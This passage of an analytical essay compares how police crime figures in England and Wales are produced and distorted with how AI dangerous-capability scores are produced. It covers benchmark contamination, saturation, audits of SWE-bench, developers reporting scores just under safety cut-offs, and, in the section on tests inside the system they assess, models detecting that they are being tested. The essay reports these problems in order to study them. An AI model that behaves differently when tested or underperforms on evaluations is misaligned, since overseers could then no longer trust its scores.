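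A similar gain in biology would be very hard to detect. Suppose we measured how often beginners succeed with the help of each of many models, and their success rate correlated at 0.60 with a general index and 0.62 with a virology test, while the index and the test correlated at 0.90. The index alone would explain 36% of the variance in success, and adding the test would raise this to 39%. Researchers would need about 140 models, with beginners' success measured accurately for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The laboratory trial only compared having language models with having none, so it did not produce a separate result for each model.

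In cybersecurity, if a model can break into a real browser, it hardly matters whether it used a special hacking ability or a general one. The distinction matters more when interpreting quiz scores and other indirect tests, because someone has to infer from the score whether the model could cause harm.

A strong general factor would also change how developers should combine their results. High scores in biology, cyber and autonomy could largely reflect the same underlying ability, so they may not be three independent warnings. Similarly, if a model underperforms on all three tests because evaluators elicited its abilities poorly, three low scores are hardly more reassuring than one.

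Domain tests are probably most useful for finding exceptions. If virology scores had a correlation of 0.90 with a general index and a standard deviation of 15 points, a model's virology score would usually be within about 7 points of what the index predicts. If a model scored 20 points above the prediction, evaluators would need to find out why. Its developer might have trained it on an unusual amount of virology, or the test questions might have leaked into its training data.

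## How are official crime figures made, and what do they measure?

An event enters the official crime count only after several people have made decisions about it. If they start deciding differently, the figure changes even when the amount of crime stays the same. England and Wales are a good place to study this because they have two main sources to compare, police records of crime and the Crime Survey for England and Wales. For the survey, interviewers ask people in a sample of households what crimes they have experienced in the past 12 months.

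### One night at a patio door

HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), a report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, describes a woman who called the police at night after hearing someone try the handle of her patio door and scrape at the lock. When she turned on the light, she heard the person run away. The police arrived quickly but didn't record a crime. They told her that this was merely a suspicious act, since they couldn't know what the person had intended.

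Her case dropped out of the count when the police decided not to record it, but it could have dropped out at several other points.

Crime figures depend on how the law defines each offence. Trying a stranger's door in order to get in and steal is attempted burglary, but a drunk neighbour who tries the wrong door by mistake isn't attempting one, even though he makes the same noise. Controlling or coercive behaviour in a relationship became an offence in England and Wales only in 2015, so nobody could count it as one before then. The police figures also leave out many minor offences. They cover offences that a jury could try, plus common assault, according to the UK Office for Statistics Regulation's 2024 review, *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*.

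**Noticing.** If the woman had slept through the noise, she might have found a scratched lock in the morning and thought nothing of it. Some offences, such as drug possession, have no victim to notice them, so the number counted depends heavily on how often the police search people.

The woman phoned the police, but in 2013–14 victims reported only about 43% of the crimes they described to the survey, counting only the types of crime that both sources cover.

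**Recording.** The Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, writes the counting rules. Police must record a crime against a victim if the reported events probably amount to a crime in law and there is no credible evidence to the contrary. In one case, HMIC, the police inspectorate, concluded that officers should have recorded an attempted burglary, because the intruder's intention mattered only for deciding whether to charge him. The rules themselves exclude some events from the count. If a passer-by reports a street robbery and the police can't find the victim, they log an incident but not a crime.

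**Classifying and counting.** The police could also have recorded the scraped lock as criminal damage, which would have added one to a different total. The rules also determine how many crimes the police count. If a burglar takes car keys from a house and steals the car, and there is only one victim, the police record one crime, although a court could convict the burglar of two. If a gang assaults two people, the police record two crimes.

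Police can later cancel the record of a crime, which removes it from the official figures, if new information shows that no crime took place. For example, the owner of a car reported stolen may remember parking it on another street. HMIC reviewed 3,246 cancellations and found that 664 were wrong, including over 200 for reports of rape.

### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term *dark figure* for crime that does not enter the official count. The survey provides an estimate of part of it. In 2013–14, victims reported about 43% of comparable crimes to the police, who recorded about 81% of the number that victims said they had reported. The table applies those rates to 1,000 crimes.

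| What happens to 1,000 crimes that victims describe to the survey | Number |
|---|---|
| Victims don't report them | 570 |
| Victims report them, but police don't record them | 82 |
| Police record them | 348 |

The dark figure here is 652 crimes, most of which victims never reported to the police. If the police recorded every crime reported to them, it would still be 570. The real dark figure is probably larger, because the survey also misses crimes that victims didn't notice, forgot or chose not to tell an interviewer about.

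The dark figure also varies a lot between offences. Victims report most burglaries, because home insurers typically ask for a police reference number, but many fraud victims don't contact the police. If more people bought home insurance, the police might record more burglaries even if the number of break-ins stayed the same. Members of the public in HMIC's discussion groups said people might also not report a crime because they expect the police to do nothing, worry about wasting police time on something petty, or fear the offender.

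### Who produces the rate?

The American sociologists Kitsuse and Cicourel (1963), in *Una nota sobre los usos de las estadísticas oficiales* (the Spanish translation of their paper), rejected the intuitive view that the dark figure is an error and that the police would capture the true crime rate if everyone did their job. The sociologist Robert Merton had complained that layers of error separate the real rate of deviant behaviour from the recorded one. Kitsuse and Cicourel replied that this complaint assumes some acts are deviant regardless of whether anyone treats them as deviant.

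Kitsuse and Cicourel thought that researchers were confusing what leads people to behave in a certain way with what leads an organisation to add a case to its statistics. A theory of why teenagers steal doesn't necessarily explain why a town has a high official rate of juvenile theft. They saw official statistics as a good record of the people whom organisations have identified and processed as offenders, and therefore as evidence about how those organisations work.

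Cicourel's early findings covered two Californian communities of about 100,000 people each. The one with a slightly larger population and a higher rate of adult crime had only 3,200 confirmed or suspected juvenile cases, while the other had about 8,000. The first had two officers for juvenile work and the second had five, which comes to 1,600 cases per officer in both places. This suggests that the number of cases depended on how many officers were available to open them. But a town with more delinquency might also hire more officers, and two communities aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

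Kitsuse and Cicourel wrote that criminal behaviour is real and that sociologists can reasonably ask what causes it. But they objected to using official crime rates as a direct measure of that behaviour.

Wheeler (1967), in *Criminal Statistics*, turned a similar idea into a practical proposal. He wanted researchers to treat a crime rate as the joint product of offenders, citizens and police. In a simplified form:

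recorded crimes = crimes committed × share that citizens report × share of those that police record

Here is an invented example with two towns of the same size.

| | Burglaries committed | Share reported | Share of those recorded | Recorded burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1,000 | 60% | 80% | 480 |
| Town B | 800 | 80% | 90% | 576 |

Town B has 20% fewer burglaries, but its official figure is 20% higher, because its residents trust the police more and its officers keep better records.

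Most people who work with crime statistics already knew that reporting and policing vary. Wheeler suggested explaining that variation instead of treating it as an error to eliminate. He described a study in which the political scientist James Q. Wilson compared a highly professional police force on the West Coast with an old-fashioned one in the East. The professional force was more likely to pick up young people for minor offences and arrested far more of them. In another study, neighbours in a low-delinquency community tended to step in when they saw children getting into trouble, so fewer cases reached the police. Wheeler also repeated a police captain's claim that calls about crimes in progress fell when people got televisions and stopped watching the street, but he admitted that some of his own examples were of doubtful validity.

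He wanted agencies such as the FBI to collect data on the people who complain, their communities, the officers who respond and the departments they work for. Researchers could then compare places with similar policing, and would have a better chance of learning how much offenders' behaviour differs from place to place.

Wheeler partly accepted the objection that crime is easier to count than other kinds of deviance, since statutes define burglary or arson much more sharply than psychiatrists define psychosis. But he pointed out that police enforce some laws and neglect others. American definitions of juvenile delinquency were also so broad at the time that they included truancy and disobeying one's parents.

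### The realist reply

Walter Gove, Michael Hughes and Michael Geerken argued in 1985 that the FBI's national crime reports were, with minor qualifications, a valid indicator of "index crimes", a list of serious offences that includes homicide, robbery, burglary and car theft. Victims are more likely to report events that they consider serious, and police are more likely to record them, so the crimes missing from police figures are mostly minor. Victim surveys include many of these minor incidents. On this view, survey and police counts differ partly because they measure different things, not just because of police failure.

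Police figures can be useful even if they miss most crimes. If the police in every city recorded 40% of robberies every year, their figures would rank the cities correctly and show the right trend. The figures are misleading when that share differs between cities or changes over time.

HMIC's audit of over 10,000 reports partly tests the realist argument, because it shows how often police failed to record crimes people reported to them.

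| Type of crime | Share of reported crimes that police didn't record |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 11% |
| Criminal damage | 14% |
| Sexual offences | 26% |
| Violence | 33% |
| All crime except fraud | 19% |

The burglary figure fits the realist view fairly well, but the figure for sexual offences doesn't. If seriousness mattered most, police should have recorded sexual offences more reliably than criminal damage. The auditors found 37 reports of rape that police had not recorded as crimes. In 22 of these, a supervisor had wrongly decided not to record a crime, without an adequate explanation. The violence figure is harder to interpret because the category includes many minor assaults, which might account for most of the unrecorded crimes.

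I think the realists are right about homicide, and that their case is weakest when recording a crime depends on whether an officer believes the victim. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which publishes both sets of figures, prefers police data for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons, and the survey for long-term trends in violence, theft, criminal damage and fraud. It prefers the survey for burglary too, even though police record burglary better than most crimes.

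### What a victim survey adds and misses

The survey began in 1981, and its methods have changed little since. It counts crimes whether or not the victim reported them, and changes in police practice don't affect it. The Office for Statistics Regulation therefore considers it the best source for long-term trends in the crimes it covers.

The survey leaves out a lot, though. Interviewers visit households, so it misses shoplifting and other crimes against businesses. It also misses murder, because the victims can't be interviewed, and drug possession, because there is no victim to interview. ONS says the survey data cover people aged 16 and over. HMIC put the annual sample at 35,000 households, which is large for a survey but too small to give reliable figures for each police force.

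The Office for Statistics Regulation complains in its *OSR statement on statistics from the Crime Survey for England and Wales* that critics often confuse limitations with weaknesses. A limitation is a boundary on what the survey covers, such as its exclusion of crimes against businesses, while a weakness is an error that makes the estimates worse within that boundary. The survey can therefore be a good measure of crimes against people in households even though it can't measure shoplifting.

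Survey figures also depend on the organisation that produces them. Its staff choose the questions, respondents have to remember what happened and when, and somebody has to decide whether each answer describes a crime. The survey now uses newly developed questions to measure domestic abuse (Elkin, 2025, *The value of ONS domestic abuse statistics*). In August 2026, ONS corrected two years of estimates of repeated harassment because it had derived them wrongly. The survey is a useful check on the police figures, but we can't treat its estimates as the true crime rate.

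### How police figures lost their accreditation

To compare the sources, ONS takes the types of crime that both cover and divides the number of crimes police recorded by the number that victims in the survey said they had reported to police. If police recorded every reported crime and the survey were perfect, the ratio would be 100%.

| Period | Recorded crimes as a share of those that victims said they reported |
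|---|---|
| Before the new recording rules of 1998 and 2002 | 50% to 62% |
| First five years or so after 2002 | About 90% |
| 2011–12 and 2012–13 | 71% |
| 2013–14 | 81% |

The rise after 2002 followed a national recording standard that put more weight on the victim's account. From 2003 to 2007, external auditors also checked police records. The ratio fell after those audits ended. ONS suggested that police had gradually stopped following the standard, and HMIC agreed.

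This decline made crime appear to fall faster than it did. Between 2007–08 and 2012–13, police-recorded crime fell by 32%, while comparable crime in the survey fell by 19%. The next year, survey crime fell by 14% but recorded crime fell by only 2%, because police were recording a larger share of what victims reported.

In January 2014, the UK Statistics Authority removed the police figures' status as National Statistics, a label for official statistics that meet its standards of trustworthiness, quality and value. That November, after inspecting all 43 police forces, HMIC estimated that police were failing to record 19% of reported crimes, or over 800,000 a year.

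Whether police recorded a reported crime depended partly on where the report arrived. They recorded 98% of the crimes that people reported directly to a crime-recording centre and 81% of those that came through ordinary call handling. They recorded only 55% of the crimes that auditors found on separate computer systems, such as those of specialist departments. Some of this difference could reflect the type of crime, since the recording centres mainly handled less serious cases. But the separate systems also held reports of serious crimes, including sexual offences and violence against children and vulnerable adults.

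HMIC mostly blamed poor supervision and officers' ignorance of the rules, but it also looked for deliberate manipulation. Over 17,000 police officers and staff answered an online survey. About 8,600 of them made recording decisions, and about a fifth of that group said they had felt pressure not to record a crime in the previous six months. This isn't a reliable estimate for the police as a whole, because respondents chose to take part and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. The inspectors also wrote to 20 witnesses who had apparently told Parliament of direct evidence of such pressure, but got no substantive evidence from them.

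They did find some examples themselves. In one force, an assistant chief constable was worried about the number of burglaries and robberies, which the force had a target to reduce. He emailed all staff telling them to investigate reports before recording them as crimes. In another case, someone had punched and kicked a young woman and taken her new trainers and house keys. An officer first recorded a robbery, but the investigating officer changed it to an assault because he thought her trainers had probably fallen off.

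### More recorded crime without more crime

Police recording of crime had improved a lot by the time of the regulator's 2024 review. Inspectors estimated that police recorded 80.5% of reported crimes, excluding fraud, in 2014 and 92.4% by the end of the 2021–22 inspection programme. If victims had reported one million such crimes in both periods, recorded crime would have risen from 805,000 to 924,000.

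- At 80.5%, police would record 805,000 crimes.
- At 92.4%, they would record 924,000.

Recorded crime would rise by 119,000, or 14.8%, with no increase in the crimes that victims suffered or reported. The percentage rise would be larger for offences that police used to record less reliably. If the recording rate for violence rose from 67% to 92%, recorded violence would rise by 37%.

Ashmore, in *Police recorded crime rises 13%*, reported an increase from 4.6 million to 5.2 million crimes in the year to June 2017. ONS warned that some of the rise came from better recording, though an ONS statistician said that incidents had risen too. The survey suggested that crime overall was falling.

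Police can also record too many events as crimes. The inspectorate, some police forces and others told the Office for Statistics Regulation that pressure to do well in inspections had led some forces to record doubtful events as crimes, in case inspectors failed them for leaving them out. The inspectorate thought that several forces were over-recording in some way. The 92.4% figure doesn't measure over-recording, because it is the share of real crimes that police recorded.

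In its review, the regulator expressed greater confidence in the police data but didn't restore their accreditation. It spoke to only nine forces in detail, and accuracy still varied widely across the country, from 84% in Devon and Cornwall to nearly 97% in Kent. It was also concerned that the Home Office, which collects the data, knew too little about how forces checked them.

The regulator suspended the survey's own accreditation in July 2022, at ONS's request, because fewer people were agreeing to face-to-face interviews than before the pandemic and ONS had collected data over a shorter period. Humpherson (2024), in *Accreditation of the estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales*, restored it, starting with the release of 24 October 2024. For over two years, neither main source had accreditation. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (July 2026) describes the survey estimates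 as accredited official statistics and the police figures only as official statistics.

### When the definition changes

Until 2013, the FBI's main national statistics defined rape as "the carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". This wording dated from the 1920s and left out male victims and many kinds of assault. The revised definition covers penetration without consent, whatever the victim's sex, and doesn't require force. For 2014, the FBI estimated about 84,000 rapes under the old definition and about 117,000 under the new one, roughly 39% more. Both figures are for the same year, so the difference comes from the definition and not from a change in offenders' behaviour. The revision changed what the FBI counted but not what prosecutors could charge, which is set by state and federal laws.

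Smaller rule changes can have similar effects. From 2017, police in England and Wales had to record two crimes in certain cases where one of the offences was harassment, stalking or controlling behaviour. The Home Office reversed this in 2023. If a man stalked his former partner and also damaged her car, the police might have recorded two crimes in 2022 but only one in 2024. Police forces generally welcomed the simpler rule, but some people worried that it would make patterns of domestic abuse harder to see. The change also means inspectors can't compare forces' recording accuracy before and after it.

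If the definition of a crime stays the same, better recording brings the count closer to the number of such crimes reported. A new definition changes what is being counted, so the old and new totals can both be accurate. For several years, the FBI published rape estimates under both its old and new definitions, so readers could follow the trend without mistaking the change in definition for a sudden rise in rape.

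## How far are capability scores like crime figures?

When the FBI broadened its definition of rape, its estimate of the number of rapes rose even though offenders' behavior had not changed. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol also differed only because each used a different rule for handling cheating. Someone who sees only one of these numbers can't tell how much it depends on the rule.

The table compares police-recorded crime in England and Wales with dangerous-capability scores. This analogy suggests where to look for faults in the scores, but it isn't evidence that they have the same faults as crime figures.

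| | Police-recorded crime | Dangerous-capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the category | Parliament and the courts define offences, and the Home Office writes the counting rules | Mostly developers, who write their own thresholds, and the people who design the tests |
| Who counts | Police forces | Developers, government institutes and outside evaluators |
| What the counting rule decides | Whether a burglary followed by a car theft is one crime or two | Whether partly correct answers earn credit, and whether cheating is a failure |
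| What stays uncounted | Crimes that victims don't notice or report, or that police don't record | Abilities that evaluators don't test or fail to elicit |
| Second independent measure | A large survey of victims | A few trials with human participants, and demonstrations on real software |
| Who audits | A police inspectorate and a statistics regulator | Mostly developers and outside researchers, when they choose to |
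| What the counter gains from a low number | A reputation for controlling crime | Freedom from costly safeguards |
| What the counter gains from a high number | A case for more officers, or a better inspection result | Publicity, or a reputation for caution |

### Working with somebody else's definition

Capability scores are in a worse position than crime figures when it comes to who sets the definitions. Anthropic could reword its own CB-2 threshold, whereas a chief constable can't redefine burglary to bring down a high count.

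But the people who count crimes can affect the total even when they can't change the definition. Seidman and Couzens (1974), in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, studied Washington, D.C., which Richard Nixon had proposed as a national laboratory for his crime policies. The FBI's main total, the Crime Index, excluded thefts under $50. A new police chief took over in August 1969 and reportedly threatened to replace commanders who couldn't reduce crime. A newspaper reporter then found thefts that police had valued at about $49, although insurers had paid some victims several hundred dollars more.

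The police replied that valuing stolen property is difficult and that mistakes had always happened. Seidman and Couzens therefore checked whether the mistakes had changed. Inflation should slowly push more thefts over the $50 line, and in other large cities the share above it was generally rising. In Washington, that share rose until 1969 and then dropped sharply. Recorded thefts of $50 or more fell by 2,094 in 1970, which was 72% of the net fall in the city's Crime Index.

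The police instead attributed the pattern to stations starting to report petty thefts they used to keep in local complaint books. Seidman and Couzens removed thefts under $5 from the figures, but the pattern remained. They concluded that at least part of the recorded fall in crime came from police downgrading thefts and, to a lesser extent, burglaries.

A capability cut-off creates the same temptation as the $50 line. Suppose a policy requires safeguards at a score of 50%, and a model gets 49% with one prompt and 52% with another. Both scores are honest measurements, but the developer saves money by reporting the lower one. Outsiders could check for this in much the same way as Seidman and Couzens did, by testing whether scores bunch just below the cut-offs that trigger safeguards but not at the same point on similar tests that have no consequences. They would need results from far more models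 than one developer releases in a year.

The Crime Index also counted a murder and a $50 theft equally. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and finds that 79% similarly ignore severity, reducing safety to a pass-or-fail rate. A virology test has this fault if a question about a minor laboratory nuisance counts as much as one about the problem that stops most beginners. Evaluators could weight the questions, but they would have to agree on the weights, and Seidman and Couzens doubted that people would ever agree on the relative seriousness of crimes.

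### Abilities nobody has found yet

Crimes that victims don't report resemble abilities that evaluators fail to elicit. In both cases the recorded figure is often too low, and more effort by the people counting raises it. Suppose two successive models could each solve 60 of 100 tasks with ideal prompts and tools. If evaluators elicit 70% of the first model's ability and 90% of the second's, the models will score 42 and 54. The second model will look more capable, just as better police recording can make crime appear to rise.

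Evaluators can retest last year's model with this year's methods if its developer has kept it, which gives them an advantage over the police, who cannot repeat last year's burglary responses with better-trained officers.

Victim surveys, however, give the police an estimate of how many crimes they miss, while evaluators have no similar estimate for abilities. Evaluators usually learn that they missed an ability only when someone else gets the same model to demonstrate it.

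### Who wants a low number?

A police force usually looks better with less recorded crime, although strict inspections can push the other way.

AI developers also have mixed incentives. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan, then at METR, observes that AI companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores as evidence that their models are safe. But companies want high scores on tests of useful skills, because high scores attract customers.

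Sometimes a high score is both an advertisement for a model and a possible warning about it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), developers routinely reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, when they released new models. OpenAI also tracks progress in these skills under its Preparedness Framework. A developer that reported a lower score to understate the danger would therefore also have made its model less attractive to customers. The incentive to understate is probably stronger for a virology test, since few customers choose a chatbot for its virology skills.

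### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

The psychologist Donald Campbell, who had helped devise the multitrait-multimethod matrix, generalized problems like Washington's into two laws. In a paper from the 1970s, republished as Campbell (2011), he argues that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and that the indicator will also tend to distort the activity it monitors.

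The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. The better-known version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The entry *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's open scholarship glossary attributes that wording to Strathern in 1997.

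Campbell's second law adds to Goodhart's that a measure under pressure can harm people as well as mislead them. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he hadn't committed. The clearance rate became inaccurate, and courts gave lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to more crimes.

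Campbell's account of a teaching experiment in Texarkana is the closest parallel to AI testing. Schools paid contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended themselves with an operational definition, saying that the agreed goal was to improve scores on that test and that they had done so. Most people considered this scandalous. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but not when they aimed at the scores.

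Campbell also compared Chicago's election and census figures. The city had elaborate precautions against fraud in elections and few in the census, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long determined who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of census data until recently. This suggests that a capability test may be most trustworthy before anyone attaches consequences to it. Evidence that a virology test was sound as a research tool in 2024 may therefore not show that it is sound once a high score can delay a model's release.

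### Contamination and saturation

Contamination can produce the same result as the Texarkana contractors did without anyone intending to cheat, because developers collect training data from public websites where test questions appear. If contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, its developer might add unnecessary safeguards, or people might stop believing high scores.

Saturation is a different problem. A test that every new model passes may still be accurate, but it no longer separates the models. The Next Web (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, reports that the company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help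 of extra training and human expertise. Slater's company sells security testing, so he has a commercial reason to call other tests inadequate, but AISI has had similar trouble with its own cyber tasks.

Once a model has solved all 100 problems in a benchmark, the benchmark can't measure whether it could solve harder ones. Crime counts can't become saturated in this way because they have no maximum.

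### Two audits of coding benchmarks

In each SWE-bench Verified problem, a model must fix a fault in the code of a real software project, and hidden tests check the result. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. This could have meant that models were improving slowly or that something was wrong with the remaining problems.

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

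- In 49 problems, the tests required particular details of the solution and rejected other correct ones. One test required a function with a specific name, although the problem description never mentioned it.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve from the description alone, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score at most 83.6%. The best score was therefore already close to that limit.

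OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. In a wider check, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some problems. These models had therefore seen some of the material, but the check didn't measure how many points each had gained from it.

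OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro too. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

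If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with a score of 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have lax tests that accept incomplete fixes. Where tests are too strict, a model may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement. Audits also need a rule for counting faults, because the auditors disagreed about how common lax tests were. The engineers marked 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks as mainly having this fault, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents.

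Most of these faults, like most of those that HMIC's inspectors found in police records, weren't deliberate. Most of the broken coding tasks resulted from how people built the benchmarks, before anyone had a reason to game them. Engineers had written the hidden tests to check one particular change to a program rather than to accept every correct solution.

Both kinds of audit can also miss errors because of what the auditors check. The inspectors' figures leave out over-recording. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was good at finding correct answers that the tests rejected but not at finding wrong answers that they accepted.

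HMIC, an outside body, inspected police forces that had no choice about it, whereas OpenAI audited tests that it used to judge its own models, and it had created SWE-bench Verified itself. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results, especially as it had to retract its own advice. But the difference matters because outsiders shouldn't have to depend on a company's willingness to publish results that embarrass it.

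The audits also give reason to worry about tests that outsiders can't inspect. Three experts independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and at least 16% of the problems still had serious flaws. A private virology test is less likely to leak into training data, but a mistake in its answer key could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Tests inside the system they assess

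Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that the same competition and incentives shape both AI tests and the models they measure, so the tests aren't external to the models. Developers learn what evaluators look for and adapt to it. The article compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. Models can sometimes detect tests too, even when developers haven't designed them to do so.

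Police figures have a similar problem, since police both fight crime and count it. Campbell thought that for many offences, changes in the rate reflected changes in police activity more than changes in the number of criminal acts.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models incorporate the lessons of an evaluation during the evaluation itself. The results affect later versions when a developer trains on similar tasks or uses the scores to choose between versions. People still make those decisions, so a developer can keep a test away from the team that trains the model.

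In dangerous-capability testing, the pressure can also lower scores. Suppose a developer tries to remove weapons-related knowledge from a model and keeps adjusting the method until the model fails WMDP. The model may lose the answers to those questions but keep related knowledge that the test doesn't cover. Its low score would then be much weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model that had never learned the subject.

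Gasser and colleagues think every metric loses its value under enough pressure, and they recommend that benchmarks expire unless someone validates them again. They also cite the Hubble Space Telescope, whose misshapen mirror passed its tests before launch because the testing instruments were faulty and nobody made an effective independent check. Unlike in the Volkswagen case, nobody was gaming the test, and a longer or stricter test with the same instruments would have repeated the mistake.

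### Where the likeness fails

*Crime statistics*, an opinion piece from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, denies that there is any "actual amount of crime", because what counts as crime depends on the law. If Parliament abolished the offence of burglary, the number of recorded burglaries would fall to zero. A society can also create more crime by making something else illegal.

A model's ability to do a task doesn't depend on a definition the way a crime does, so evaluators can disagree about what to call an ability and still agree that the model has it. The comparison with crime works better for the word "dangerous", because people have to decide how much potential harm is unacceptable, much as legislators decide which acts to punish.

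Crime rates also describe what happened in a population over a period, whereas a capability score describes what one system did under conditions that an evaluator chose. An evaluator can repeat a test and change one condition at a time, which is impossible with a year's crime. But the score leaves out the people who might use the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators ask how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm, compared with the tools an attacker already has. To answer that, evaluators need information about attackers as well as the model.

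The most serious difference is that most crimes have victims who can answer a survey. Nobody can run such a survey for catastrophic misuse of AI, because there are few cases or none. We would learn little even from a long period without an attack. If attacks happened independently at a constant rate, then after ten years without one, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would still run from zero to about one attack every three years.

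This problem is worst for biological weapons. Companies do suffer cyberattacks, so investigators could ask them how often an AI system was involved, though many wouldn't know.

Capability scores differ from crime figures in two ways. Whether a model can do a task is a more definite fact than how much crime there is, but it's harder to find out whether a score predicts harm than whether police figures match victims' experience.

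### Unemployment and the poverty line

A measure that depends on a convention can still be useful. Most countries count a person as unemployed if they have no job, have recently looked for one and could start soon. They don't count someone who wants a job but has given up looking.

In a hypothetical town, 600 people have jobs, 50 are looking for one, and another 50 want one but have stopped looking. The unemployment rate is 50 out of 650, or 7.7%. If 20 of the people looking give up, the rate falls to 30 out of 630, or 4.8%, although nobody has found work. A broader rate that counts everyone without a job who wants one would stay at 100 out of 700, or 14.3%.

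Both rates are accurate measures of different things. Neither is the one true rate, and a government can publish both. Economists can also compare this year's rate with last year's, because interviewers ask a random sample of people much the same questions each time. A statistician who miscounts the people looking for work has still made an error, even though people chose the definition of unemployment.

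Poverty lines are even more obviously a matter of convention. The official American line dates from the 1960s, when Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, multiplied the cost of a cheap but adequate diet by three, because families then spent roughly a third of their income on food. The government has since mostly just adjusted the line for inflation, although food now takes a smaller share of family budgets. The official measure also counts only cash income before tax, so a tax credit can help a family pay its rent without lifting it out of official poverty.

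The European Union usually sets its poverty line at 60% of a country's median income, while the American line is fixed in real terms. If everyone's real income doubled, the same families would still be below the European line, but many American families would rise above theirs. AI rules can also use relative or fixed thresholds. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology is more like the American line. A relative definition is useful to a regulator who wants to watch the leading companies, but a fixed one is better for judging whether a model can do a certain amount of harm.

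Conventional statistics are useful partly because their rules stay the same long enough to produce a trend. The American poverty line has lasted about sixty years. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later, and its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted about five months.

The units also differ. Unlike a rise of one percentage point in unemployment, which corresponds to a number of people, a one-point rise on a benchmark corresponds to whichever questions the model happened to get right. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that benchmark scores can loosely rank models and track whether a model can do something yet, but are very unreliable for judging how fast AI is improving.

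Campbell's examples suggest that pressure doesn't always ruin a measure. He noted that the American cost-of-living index was already used regularly in political decisions, yet seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted researchers to study how institutions like the one behind it protect their figures. One plausible reason for the index's resistance is that the statisticians who compile it don't set prices and don't lose their jobs when prices rise. A developer that tests its own model, however, builds the model and has a stake in the result.

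### Do benchmarks mainly express power?

Branford and Kraft (2026) would probably consider this too generous to benchmarks. In *The Benchmark Trap*, they argue that benchmarks direct other people's work towards goals that mostly benefit rich companies. A few well-funded institutions create the most popular tests, high scores bring prestige and customers, and researchers who want recognition have to compete on terms they didn't set. Groups without enough computing power can't compete, and work on less widely spoken languages gets little attention because the leading tests are mostly in English.

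They call this a structural injustice, a concept from the philosopher Iris Marion Young. Most of the people involved mean well, and the harm accumulates from many ordinary decisions. They also consider it avoidable, because the largest companies could change the system but haven't.

Some of the evidence is about companies bending the rules. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and neither organisation disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced impressive results on the benchmark. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that it had used different versions of the model for different tests.

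Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half of the benchmarks either relied on a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence for their construct validity.

These are good reasons for suspicion, but a company's influence over a test doesn't settle whether the test is accurate. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath gave outsiders a reason to check whether the model had seen the problems, but it didn't show that the model's solutions were wrong. Unemployment statistics also reflect decisions about whose work counts, since a parent who cares for children at home without pay isn't counted as employed. That convention deserves criticism, but an unemployment rate can still be accurate under its definition.

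Branford and Kraft accept that science will always need some shared standards. They object to treating those standards as neutral and universal, and they want groups with different views to test them. A conventional measure can still be accurate if they are right. The two positions conflict only if someone claims that scores reflect nothing but the interests of the people who produce them, and GPT-6 Astra's working attacks on real software count against that claim.

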